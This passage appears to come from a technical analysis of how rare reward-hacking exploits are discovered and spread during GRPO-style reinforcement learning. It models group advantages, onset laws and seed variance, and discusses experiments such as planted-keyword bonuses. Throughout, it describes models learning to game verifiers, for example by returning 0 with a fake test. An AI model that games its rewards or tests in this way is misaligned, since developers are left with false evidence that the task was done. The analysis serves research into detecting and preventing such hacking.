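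where $p$ is the success probability after the previous iteration and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For $p$ of 1 in 10,000, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 100. This quantity is the gap between a success's advantage and a failure's when the average and spread come from the whole distribution of answers. In a real group of 16, the gap cannot exceed 4.13, since at least one rollout must succeed for there to be a gap at all. Small groups thus limit how strongly a single update can favour a rare exploit.

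### Groups that score alike

Several papers use the term silent for a group whose rollouts all get the same reward and therefore no advantage. When each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is

$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If a model always fails a prompt except when it uses an exploit, and it finds that exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per rollout, then 99.98% of groups of 16 rollouts have no reward signal. The first group that has a signal on that prompt is the first one that contains the exploit.

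Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, each attempted 64 times by Llama 3.1 8B. The formula predicts that 44% of groups of 8 attempts would be silent, and 43% were silent when groups were drawn at random from the recorded attempts. For groups of 16, the figures were 32% and 30%. This is a weak test, because the predicted and observed figures come from the same 64 attempts per problem.

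They also count 11.2% of the problems as silent at every group size, because the model solved them in none or all of its 64 attempts. That isn't justified for the 4% it never solved, because a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would usually show no successes in 64 attempts. An exploit could have the same rate.

In a simulated training run with 6,000 one-parameter policies, the formula matched the share of silent groups at each step almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.999$), but those policies satisfy its assumptions by construction. A more realistic curve comes from a published run of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and shows how the share of prompts on which every sampled answer was correct changed during training. A fit based on the formula explained 92% of the variation in that share, while a generic levelling-off curve with two free parameters explained 98%. Bay and Yearick therefore call the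 match a consistency check.

Direct measurements show that silent groups are common in real training. Sha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 maths problems with groups of 8, and 38% of the groups were silent in the first ten steps. Ellison and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 17,398 problems with the same group size, and 54% of the groups were silent over the whole run. Both figures include groups in which every rollout failed and groups in which every rollout succeeded.

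A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward can still change the model, because training often includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model towards a reference model regardless of the rewards. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems the model could not solve. The reward and the reward-driven part of the loss stayed at zero, but the penalty made the shortest answers much shorter. Such drift could change an exploit's probability before any rollout contains it.

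Partial credit can also give a group a training signal when no rollout finds an exploit. Under Deng and colleagues' reward, if 13 honest failures compile and 3 don't, the compiling rollouts get a normalized advantage of 0.48 and the others get −2.08. These values would be the same if the gap between the two rewards were 3 points instead of 0.5. Training on an unsolvable prompt can therefore reinforce compiling code long before any rollout finds an exploit.

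Many developers avoid wasting updates on silent groups. DAPO discards them and generates more rollouts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. In Sha and colleagues' runs, this raised the number of rollouts per step from 64 to about 138. This should also make exploits easier to find. Prompts on which the model always fails produce the most silent groups, so if the software redraws the same prompt, the extra rollouts go to the prompts where an exploit would receive the largest advantage. None of these papers tested for exploits, so this is an inference from the method.

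Drawing more rollouts doesn't help much when a behaviour is extremely rare. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to recover from errors that another copy of the model had planted in their reasoning. At first the models almost never recovered, and many batches contained no successes. A larger group of rollouts is more likely to include a recovery, but it uses more compute and doesn't make recovery more likely in each rollout. Li and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate repairs it had written itself when a prompt pointed out the error. Examples of exploits in the training data could accidentally make exploits more likely in the same way.

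### Honest successes in the same group

So far the finder has been the only rollout to succeed. Now let honest rollouts succeed with probability $q$. If $h$ of the other $G-1$ rollouts succeed honestly, the finder's advantage is

$$A_{\text{finder}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-1-h}{h+1}}.$$

At $G=16$ this falls from 3.87 with no honest success to 2.65 with one, 1.73 with three and 1 with seven. If all fifteen succeed, the group is silent. Averaging over $h$, which follows a binomial distribution, gives the finder's expected advantage for a rare exploit:

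| Honest success rate $q$ | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.87 | 7.94 |
| 5% | 3.10 | 4.12 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.33 |

With 16 rollouts per prompt, training reinforces an exploit four times as strongly on a prompt the model never solves as on one it solves half the time, and nearly fourteen times as strongly as on one it solves 90% of the time. Extra rollouts also matter most on prompts the model never solves. On those prompts, going from 16 to 64 rollouts doubles the advantage of the rollout that finds the exploit, but on prompts the model solves a quarter of the time, it adds only about 4%.

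Honest successes also compete with the exploit for probability. Every success in a group gets the same advantage, so the total push on each kind of success depends on how often it appears. If the model solves a prompt a quarter of the time, a group of 16 contains about four honest solutions and almost never contains an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding honest success as a third outcome to the simple model gives an expected push of 0.41 on honest solutions and 0.000016 on the exploit, so the exploit becomes less likely relative to honest solutions on that prompt. This competition doesn't occur on prompts that the model never solves.

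Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts more weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99 in 150 steps, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division. This helps when the successes are legitimate, but an exploit on a hard prompt gets the same boost because the verifier gives both the same score.

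This may explain a result from Deng and colleagues, whose models began hacking earlier when training went from easy prompts to hard ones than under many other orderings. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard prompts late in training, where correct rollouts are rarer and compete less with hacks. The order also changes how much the model has learned by the time it reaches the hard prompts, so the result alone doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

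### Spurious advantage

A lone success can also be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use the term spurious advantage for the part of GRPO's signal that comes from correct answers reached without reasoning. They split the success rate $s$ into two parts:

$$s = r + (1-r)c,$$

where $r$ is the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer and $c$ is the chance that it gets there otherwise. On a multiple-choice question with four options, $c$ is about 1/4. If the model reasons correctly 10% of the time, its success rate is 32.5%, and reasoning accounts for only 31% of its correct answers. Sixteen pure guesses would contain four correct ones on average. If only one is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87.

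The problem extends beyond multiple choice. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 problems from the MATH training set by the form of their answers and classed 56% as having few enough possible answers to guess. That share includes the 23% of problems whose answers are larger integers between −100 and 100, which a random guess gets right about once in 201 attempts. Without those, the share is 33%.

A model that always answered "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of them. Guessing among those ten at random would be right only about 2% of the time, although the paper gives 20.6% as the accuracy of that strategy.

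Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage with SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout 1, however many others succeed, and every wrong rollout minus the ratio of correct to wrong rollouts, so the advantages still add up to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 MATH problems with groups of 16 for up to 1,000 steps. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 36.6% with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model on a harder set of benchmarks, the averages were 43.8% and 42.8%. A 7-billion-parameter search agent reached 37.8% with SignBalance, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, the system they based its training on.

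SignBalance's gains over GRPO were largest where answers are easiest to guess. On SAT maths questions, the smallest model scored 71.9% with SignBalance and 65.6% with GRPO. On MATH-500, which has open answers, it scored 53.6% with SignBalance and 56.6% with GRPO. Every SAT score is a multiple of 1/64, so the gain there is probably four questions. The reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen by the same eight-benchmark average that is reported, which favours lucky checkpoints. DAPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage formula, reached 36.3% on that average, nearly as high as SignBalance. The results are consistent with spurious advantage doing some harm, but they don't show that it is the main cause of the differences.

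If all sixteen rollouts guess and one is right, the correct guess gets an advantage of 3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each, so the advantages sum to zero. The update makes the correct option more likely on that prompt but gives guessing in general no net push. Guessing gains only when the rollouts that attempt to reason succeed less often than chance. But when an exploit works every time, no failed attempts offset the advantage of the rollout that finds it.

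SignBalance would weaken the push on a rare exploit but not remove it. In the simple model, the expected push is about $p$ for any group size, compared with $3.87p$ for GRPO with groups of 16 and $7.94p$ with groups of 64. Extra rollouts per prompt would still help the model find the exploit, but they would no longer increase the expected push.

### From the advantage to the parameters

How much a rollout changes the model's parameters depends on more than its advantage. GRPO in its original form averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a 100-token rollout gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token rollout with the same advantage. Fatemi and colleagues show that, of two correct answers with the same advantage, the shorter one usually gets the stronger reinforcement. A function that returns 0, followed by a fake test, is often shorter than a real solution and so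 benefits from this weighting, but an exploit that comes only after long reasoning doesn't.

Clipping limits how far an update can move the probability of each token. The software divides the token's probability under the current parameters by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Once that ratio passes a limit, often 1.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push. Wang and colleagues point out that clipping bounds this ratio but not the advantage. In the first update after generation, the ratio is 1, so a finder's advantage of 3.87 takes full effect. Clipping matters more when the software makes several updates from one round of rollouts, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training.

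Clipping limits each token's probability ratio separately, so an exploit that depends on four unlikely tokens can become about twice as likely ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$) before clipping removes the gradient on all of them. The parameters can also overshoot, because clipping removes a token's gradient only after its ratio has passed the limit.

The software then averages the gradient over the prompts in the batch. In the invented run, finding the exploit on one of 16 prompts adds $0.24/16$, or 0.015, to the average in the simple model. If the other fifteen groups contribute nothing, the group with the exploit supplies the entire reward signal for that step. If they have mixed rewards, their gradients add to it or oppose it. Deng and colleagues also cap the length of the combined gradient at 1, so the software scales down any longer gradient without changing its direction.

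The optimiser rescales the gradient again. Deng and colleagues use AdamW, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying every gradient by the same number therefore hardly changes the step. The doubling that comes with going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt matters only as far as the exploit's gradient grows relative to the others.

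With these settings, a new gradient enters the running average of gradients at a tenth of its size, and its contribution then shrinks by a tenth at each step. A single rewarded exploit therefore keeps moving the parameters after its rollouts are gone, with about half of the effect arriving in the first seven steps. Each update divides this average by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which dampens sudden spikes. If a parameter's gradient has been steady and an exploit makes it ten times as large for one step, the first average rises to 1.9 times its usual value and the squared average nearly doubles, so that step is only about 1.35 times the usual size.

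The change in the exploit's log-odds scales with the learning rate, which in Deng and colleagues' runs rises for ten steps and then falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the learning rate at step 300 of a 400-step run is about 15% of its peak. Finding the exploit then moves its log-odds roughly a seventh as far as finding it near the start.

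## How long a rare exploit takes to spread

One find rarely makes an exploit common. Suppose each rewarded find raises the exploit's log-odds by a fixed amount $d$, which sums up the effects of the advantage, the averaging over prompts, the optimiser and the learning rate. A rollout contains the exploit with probability $p$, so each rollout raises the log-odds by $dp$ on average. While the exploit is rare, its probability after $N$ rollouts satisfies

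$$\frac{1}{p_0}-\frac{1}{p_N}\approx dN,$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. Once the exploit is common, $1/p_N$ is negligible beside $1/p_0$, so spreading takes about $1/(dp_0)$ rollouts.

If an exploit has a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 and $d$ is 0.05, meaning that each find makes the exploit about 5% more likely, it takes an estimated 2 million rollouts to spread, or about 7,800 steps of 256 rollouts. That is twenty times the 100,000 rollouts it takes, on average, to find the exploit for the first time.

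The exploit turns up about 14 times in the first million rollouts, which only doubles its probability. The next half million rollouts double it again. After 1.98 million rollouts, the exploit still appears in only 1 rollout in 1,000. It then takes 20,000 more rollouts, or about 80 steps, to reach half of all rollouts. A developer watching the share of hacked rollouts would see almost nothing for 7,700 steps and then a jump.

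The hypothetical run of 102,400 rollouts has a 64% chance of sampling this exploit but is about twenty times too short for it to spread. With the same $d$, only exploits that start at a rate above about 1 in 5,100 would reach half of the rollouts in time. Exploits rarer than that, down to about 1 in 100,000, would probably appear at least once but not spread.

### Three laws

An exploit's onset is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts use it. The number of steps to onset depends on how the push on the log-odds changes with $p$, and three different assumptions about that change give three different laws.

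*The push is proportional to $p$.* *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) starts from the rule that, with exact gradients and one parameter per action, an action's parameter moves at a rate equal to its probability $p$ times its advantage. The expected push in a small GRPO group of $G$ rollouts, about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, is also proportional to $p$. The time to onset is then proportional to $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the exploit's initial probability. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) cites a matching lower bound, which grows as $1/c$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has during training.

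*The push is proportional to $\sqrt p$.* Bay and Yearick derive this limit for very large groups when the software divides by the standard deviation. Integrating it gives a spreading time proportional to $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

If the push is constant, the exploit's log-odds rise linearly, and the time it takes to spread is proportional to $\ln(1/p_0)$. Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how sensitive the policy is to each parameter, gives a constant push when it has exact gradients. It adds the learning rate times an action's reward to that action's parameter, however rare the action is.

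The laws give the following numbers of steps when the constant in each push is set to 1. The constants differ in practice, so only the growth from one column to the next is comparable.

| Push on the log-odds | Steps to onset | $p_0$ = 1 in 1,000 | $p_0$ = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | about $1/p_0$ | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| $\sqrt p$ | about $2/\sqrt{p_0}$ | 63 | 632 |
| constant | $\ln(1/p_0)$ | 6.9 | 11.5 |

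Rare exploits are sampled too seldom for the two faster laws to apply. The square-root law needs groups that usually contain several instances of the exploit, so an exploit with probability 1 in 100,000 would need groups of several hundred thousand rollouts. In groups of 16, the push toward the exploit follows the first law until the exploit's probability reaches roughly 1 in 16, and almost all of the waiting time has passed by then.

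The logarithmic law fails for a similar reason. When natural policy gradient is estimated from samples, it updates only the sampled action's parameter, and it divides that action's reward by its probability. If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 100,000, sampling it once would push its parameter 100,000 times as hard as that of an action with probability 1, for the same reward. The exploit would then take over at once, but finding it would still take 100,000 rollouts on average.

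Mei and Osband propose a modified update that weights each action by its advantage times its surprisal (how improbable it was). In the limiting version, the update ignores every action with a negative advantage. They prove that the policy escapes a bad habit in a time bounded by

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{habit})}{\pi_0(\text{best})},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions, $\Delta$ the gap in reward and $\varepsilon_0$ the initial probability of doing anything other than the habit. The bound is logarithmic in the starting odds, but only for a fixed $\varepsilon_0$. The theorem also requires the best action to hold at least $1/K$ of $\varepsilon_0$. If the best action is an exploit with probability $p_0$, then $\varepsilon_0$ is at most $Kp_0$, and the bound is at least $4/(\Delta p_0)$ times the logarithm. For a rare exploit, this guarantee is no faster than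 the first law.

A constant push toward the exploit is more plausible once the exploit appears in nearly every training step. If the exploit then supplies most of the gradient, AdamW's rescaling makes the update size nearly independent of the gradient size. The spread of a real exploit could therefore follow the $1/p$ law while the exploit is rare and something closer to the logarithmic law later.

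### Larger groups save steps and cost rollouts

Suppose $d$ is 0.05 in the invented run, with 16 prompts per step and groups of 16. Raising the group size to 64 reduces the push from a lone success from 0.24 to 0.12, which roughly halves the effect of each find, to 0.026. The run then needs 3.9 million rollouts instead of 2 million, but it takes about 3,800 steps instead of 7,800 because each step has 1,024 rollouts instead of 256.

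| Setting (1 in 100,000 exploit) | Steps to first find | Steps to onset | Rollouts to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 prompts × 16 rollouts | 391 | 7,800 | 2.0 million |
| 16 prompts × 64 rollouts | 98 | 3,800 | 3.9 million |
| 64 prompts × 16 rollouts | 98 | 7,800 | 8.0 million |

The last row spreads the same 1,024 rollouts per step over more prompts. The first find comes four times sooner, but each find has a quarter of the weight in the average over prompts, so onset comes no earlier. These figures leave out AdamW's rescaling, which could shrink the differences.

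Without the division by the standard deviation, groups of 64 would bring onset forward by only about 5% in training steps and use nearly four times as many rollouts. Larger groups will therefore look more dangerous when hacking is plotted against training steps than when it is plotted against rollouts. This affects how to interpret results such as Deng and colleagues' finding that more rollouts per prompt can bring onset forward.

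### An experiment with planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes closest to measuring how onset depends on starting probability. The company, which hosts AI training, gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, writing tasks with a secret bonus for using a certain word. The reward was

$$(1-w)\times\text{visible score}+w\times\text{hidden score},$$

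where the visible score measured the task in the prompt and the hidden score was 1 if the word appeared. The prompt never mentioned the bonus. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. If the batch size counts rollouts, that is 12,800 rollouts per run.

To vary the starting probability, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, with no further constraints, and trained separately on each of six words. The table gives each word's frequency before training and the number of steps until half of the stories contained it. The last three columns give the predictions of the three laws, each scaled to match the result for "midnight".

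| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | $1/p$ | $1/\sqrt p$ | $\log(1/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 165 | 58 | 28 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 83 | 41 | 25 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 | 33 | 23 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |

No single law fits the whole range of frequencies. Between "midnight" and "forgotten", the logarithmic law is almost exact. Between "copper" and "midnight", the frequency differs fivefold and the time 2.5-fold, which is close to the square-root law. From "copper" to "Tuesday", the frequency halves and the time more than doubles, as the $1/p$ law predicts. Halving the frequency adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 12 between "midnight" and "copper", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday", although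 Prime Intellect describes the relationship below 1% as flattening.

We would expect this steepening if the spread of rare words is limited by how often they appear and the spread of common words is not. A word at 1% turns up about once in every batch of 128. Solving the formula at the start of this section for the average gain per find gives about 0.05 for "Tuesday", 0.06 for "copper", 0.04 for "ocean", 0.03 for "midnight" and 0.01 for "forgotten". The gain is roughly constant for the three rarest words and then falls, as expected when several finds share a group and each gets a smaller advantage.

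The experiment appears to have one run per word, and the words differ in more than frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" shifted nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, including a 20-point shift for "iron", because the model moved to a different style of story. "Tuesday" may have been slow partly because it fits the task badly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that onset times varied substantially between several kinds of bias planted in a grader, and linked the variation to how entangled each bias was with the task.

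### The claim that no rarity is safe

Prime Intellect concludes that a low starting frequency slows a hack but does not prevent it, however rare the hack is. Its data do not extend to frequencies as low as this suggests. To the precision given, the six frequencies are 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 divided by 640. The company does not state a sample size, but it probably took 640 samples, or five batches of 128, and found "Tuesday" in only one sample.

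If so, the 95% confidence interval for "Tuesday" runs from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115, and the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. In the experiment, a word seen once in 640 samples rose to appear in nearly half of all stories within 100 steps. The experiment did not test anything rarer, and at a rate of 1 in 640 the run would include about 20 instances even if training had no effect.

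For an exploit that appears in 1 in 100,000 rollouts, the logarithmic law predicts onset after 50 steps, the square-root law after 730 and the $1/p$ law after about 25,000, all scaled to "midnight" as in the table. At 128 rollouts per step, finding the exploit once takes 781 steps on average, so a typical run could not reach onset as early as the logarithmic and square-root laws predict. The $1/p$ estimate is 250 times the length of Prime Intellect's runs.

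*Small steps no more* (2025) gives the claim some formal support. It proves that the simplest sampled policy gradient, with a separate parameter for each of a finite number of actions, converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate, however small that action's starting probability. But the result holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so it doesn't show how long convergence takes, and many real runs lower the learning rate during training. The theorem also assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. An exploit that earns full marks ties with a correct solution, so the theorem doesn't show which of them training would favor.

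A finite run without hacking is equally weak evidence for a floor. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports failing to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning alone, mainly on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, an open model family. The exploits may have been too rare to spread in those runs. Checking this would require a good estimate of their starting probability. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* notes that such an estimate can be far too low if it misses the most likely ways of writing the hack.

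### Three phases, and the effect of the visible task

In its other experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" in answers to tightly specified prompts. One prompt asked for five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lowercase and without commas, among other rules. In the runs where the model learned the hack, the share of answers containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 steps. After that, it crossed one half and stayed above it, which the company calls liftoff.

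In all of these runs, the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of liftoff, when 34% to 58% of answers contained "silver". This timing follows mostly from how Prime Intellect defines liftoff. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and the company defines liftoff as one half. Prime Intellect interprets the peak as the mechanism of hacking, the moment of maximum gradient. The variance is useful to log while it is still rising, but its peak comes too late to serve as a warning.

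The company also changed how hard the visible task was, keeping the same prompt and the same hidden word.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
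| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking appeared soonest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was hopeless or because the score was already perfect. This follows from the advantage formula. If every rollout in a group of 16 gets the same visible score, the hidden word accounts for the whole spread of rewards, and a single rollout containing it gets the full advantage of 3.87. If the visible scores instead have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the two rewards have equal weight, that rollout's average advantage is about 2.4.

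Prime Intellect reports no repeat runs, so the difference between 47 and 51 steps means little. The twofold range from 38 to 77 steps is harder to dismiss. It is as large as the effect of halving the starting frequency several times among the common words in the forest experiment.

Changes that looked protective sometimes backfired. A rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the visible task harder and encouraged the hack. A system message telling the model not to write about metals moved liftoff from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 on a 3-billion-parameter model. The company suspects that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, even though the message told the model to avoid them.

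### How a sampled exploit dies out

All the estimates so far assume that nothing makes the exploit rarer between finds. If other updates lower its log-odds by $\lambda$ per step and each step has $n$ rollouts, the exploit grows on average only while

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{nd}.$$

The exploit takes off once its probability passes this threshold, because reinforcement then raises that probability faster than honest training lowers it. If honest training halves the exploit's probability every 50 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.014, and with 256 rollouts per step and a $d$ of 0.05 the threshold is about 1 in 920. An exploit at 1 in 100,000 would keep shrinking, and a find that makes it 5% more likely would delay the decline by less than four steps. Under this pressure, an exploit can therefore be too rare to spread. Prime Intellect's forest stories had no visible constraints to satisfy, so there was little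 pressure against the hidden word.

Whether honest training suppresses an exploit depends on what the two have in common. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for rewards of 0 or 1, exact gradients and a verifier that accepts every correct answer. Let $z$ be the log-odds of hacks against correct answers, $a$ the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Then

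$$\dot z=a(1-a)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the average directions in parameter space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely. The second term always favours hacks, but it is proportional to $q$ and so almost vanishes while hacks are rare. A rare exploit's fate therefore rests on the first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If it is negative, hacks lose ground to correct answers. The sign can change as training goes on.

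An exploit can also spread slowly when an honest behaviour earns slightly less but starts out more common. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The first action can stand for an exploit that gets full marks, and the second for an honest attempt that gets most of them. The average reward starts at about 0.15, so both have large advantages, but the honest attempt is five times as common and its parameter rises more than four times as fast. The policy settles on it, and the exploit then has an advantage of only about 0.1. The policy takes over 7,000 iterations to move from the honest attempt to the exploit, even with exact gradients. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100.

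An exploit can take even longer to spread in tasks with several stages. In an example from *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), the parameter for the best action keeps falling for a long initial period, until training has made progress elsewhere. By analogy, an exploit that pays off only after several steps could become rarer while the model still handles the later steps badly.

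A KL penalty's pull towards the original model opposes an exploit's growth but doesn't single out rare exploits. In the one-parameter model, the pull is

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $\theta_0$ the starting log-odds. It shrinks with $p$ just as the push does. For groups of 16, the penalty would need a strength of about 0.17 to keep an exploit that started at 1 in 100,000 from reaching half of all rollouts. Deng and colleagues' default was 0.001. The penalty also works in the other direction: if honest training has made an exploit rarer than it was at the start, the pull is back up. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, and they count this kind of regularisation among such methods.

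Strictly speaking, the log-odds never reach minus infinity, so an exploit can always return, except while top-p sampling filters out a token it needs.

### Why runs with different seeds differ

Two runs with identical settings sample different rollouts, and the early finds are so few that luck matters. In the simple model, the wait for each new find is shorter than the last by a factor of $e^{-d}$ on average. Adding up these random waits gives a total whose standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is

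$$\sqrt{\tanh(d/2)}.$$

For a $d$ of 0.05 this is 16%, so most runs would take off between 1.7 and 2.4 million rollouts. If each find doubles the exploit's probability, it rises to 58%, because the first few finds then take up most of the time before onset. A higher learning rate thus makes onset earlier and harder to predict.

Other updates add noise. Suppose they move the exploit's log-odds up or down at random by 0.01 per step. In the 391 steps between the first finds, they would typically move it by about 0.2, four times the gain from one find. Over 7,800 steps they would typically move it by 0.9, making the exploit 2.4 times more or less likely. Under the $1/p$ law, this would shorten or lengthen the time to onset by the same factor. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five other runs of the same recipe by 23.5% on average.

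Some algorithms can also lose an action permanently by chance. Mei and colleagues analyze how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if a run keeps sampling the same one. With the plain policy gradient, it shrinks as $1/t$, slowly enough that the run keeps sampling other actions. With sampled natural policy gradient, it shrinks exponentially, and the run has a positive chance of never sampling another action. They prove that this method can settle on any action, however poor. Because popular algorithms such as PPO build on natural policy gradient, they offer this as an explanation for why practical training is so sensitive to the random seed. Their proof assumes one parameter per action and rewards without noise, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

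If the reward has a flaw, training several runs independently and keeping the best also selects for runs that found the flaw. Suppose an exploit spreads in 20% of runs and those runs score highest. A developer who trains five runs and keeps the one with the highest reward has a 67% chance of keeping one that uses the exploit.

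## Exploit discovery in games and simulated control tasks

Researchers documented reward hacking in video games and physics simulators before it became a concern in language models. The agents in those experiments began with random parameters, so they had to find exploits by chance. In a language model, however, pretraining can make an exploit fairly likely from the first step of reinforcement learning.

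### Exploring without prior knowledge

A game agent sees the screen or a list of object positions and picks an action many times per episode (one game from start to finish).

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, usually takes the action it rates highest but picks a random one with a small probability. If that probability is 10% and there are 18 actions, each action other than the highest-rated one has a 1 in 180 chance of being taken at each step. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample actions from the policy's probabilities, so exploration decreases as those probabilities concentrate on fewer actions. Developers often slow this with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favours more spread-out probabilities.

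The entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting more randomly, is hard to set. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent on an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. When the agent acted too randomly, it made too many mistakes to finish, and when it acted too predictably, it stopped learning.

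Many teams also run copies of the agent in parallel. Salimans and Chen used 1,024 copies and about 50 billion game frames. Parallel copies produce more episodes per hour and more varied data for each update. But they share one policy, so each episode has the same chance of containing an exploit as with a single copy.

Random actions also make it harder for an agent to repeat a long sequence it already knows. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this derailment. An agent that acts randomly 10% of the time, with 18 actions to choose from, completes a precise path of 100 steps about once in 20,000 tries. If an exploit lies at the end of that path, the agent will rarely reach it, even after learning the path.

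### The lock

Suppose that an agent makes $H$ choices in a row from $A$ options, and only one sequence earns any reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability

$$p = A^{-H}$$

per episode. By the sampling formula, the longest lock that a run of $N$ episodes can be expected to open has about $\ln N/\ln A$ choices.

The table uses 18 actions, the number in the Atari game Riverraid, and two run sizes from earlier sections.

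| Choices in the lock | Chance per episode | 102,400 episodes | 5.3 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 5,832 | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 105,000 | 62% | >99.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.9 million | 5.3% | 94% |
| 6 | 1 in 34 million | 0.3% | 14% |
| 7 | 1 in 612 million | 0.02% | 0.9% |

The larger run can open a lock only about 1.4 choices longer.

If every correct choice earned a small intermediate reward, the agent would need 18 tries on average to find each one in turn. A lock with six choices would then take about 108 episodes instead of 34 million, provided that the agent remembered each choice once it had earned the reward.

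Salimans and Chen tested the exponential law on a toy problem, the blind cliff walk. At each of $N$ positions, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff, and only the far end gives a reward. Random play takes on the order of $2^N$ steps to get there. They compared ordinary training with a method that starts each episode near the end of a recorded solution and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. Over 20 random seeds, the number of training steps required grew exponentially with $N$ for ordinary training and quadratically for the other method.

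To reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of making each of these five moves, and Salimans and Chen estimated that random play earns the reward about once per half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames. Fully random play for that long should have reached the key at least a hundred times. DQN may have reached it much less often because it acts randomly only part of the time, or it may have reached it a few times without learning how to return.

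Volume can fail even more clearly in simulated robotics. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) gave a robot arm with nine joints the task of putting an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO trained for a billion frames without earning a reward. Go-Explore, the method from their 2019 paper, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, restores the simulator to one of them, and takes random actions from there. It quickly found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves, while a rival method that rewards novelty found none with fifty times as many frames.

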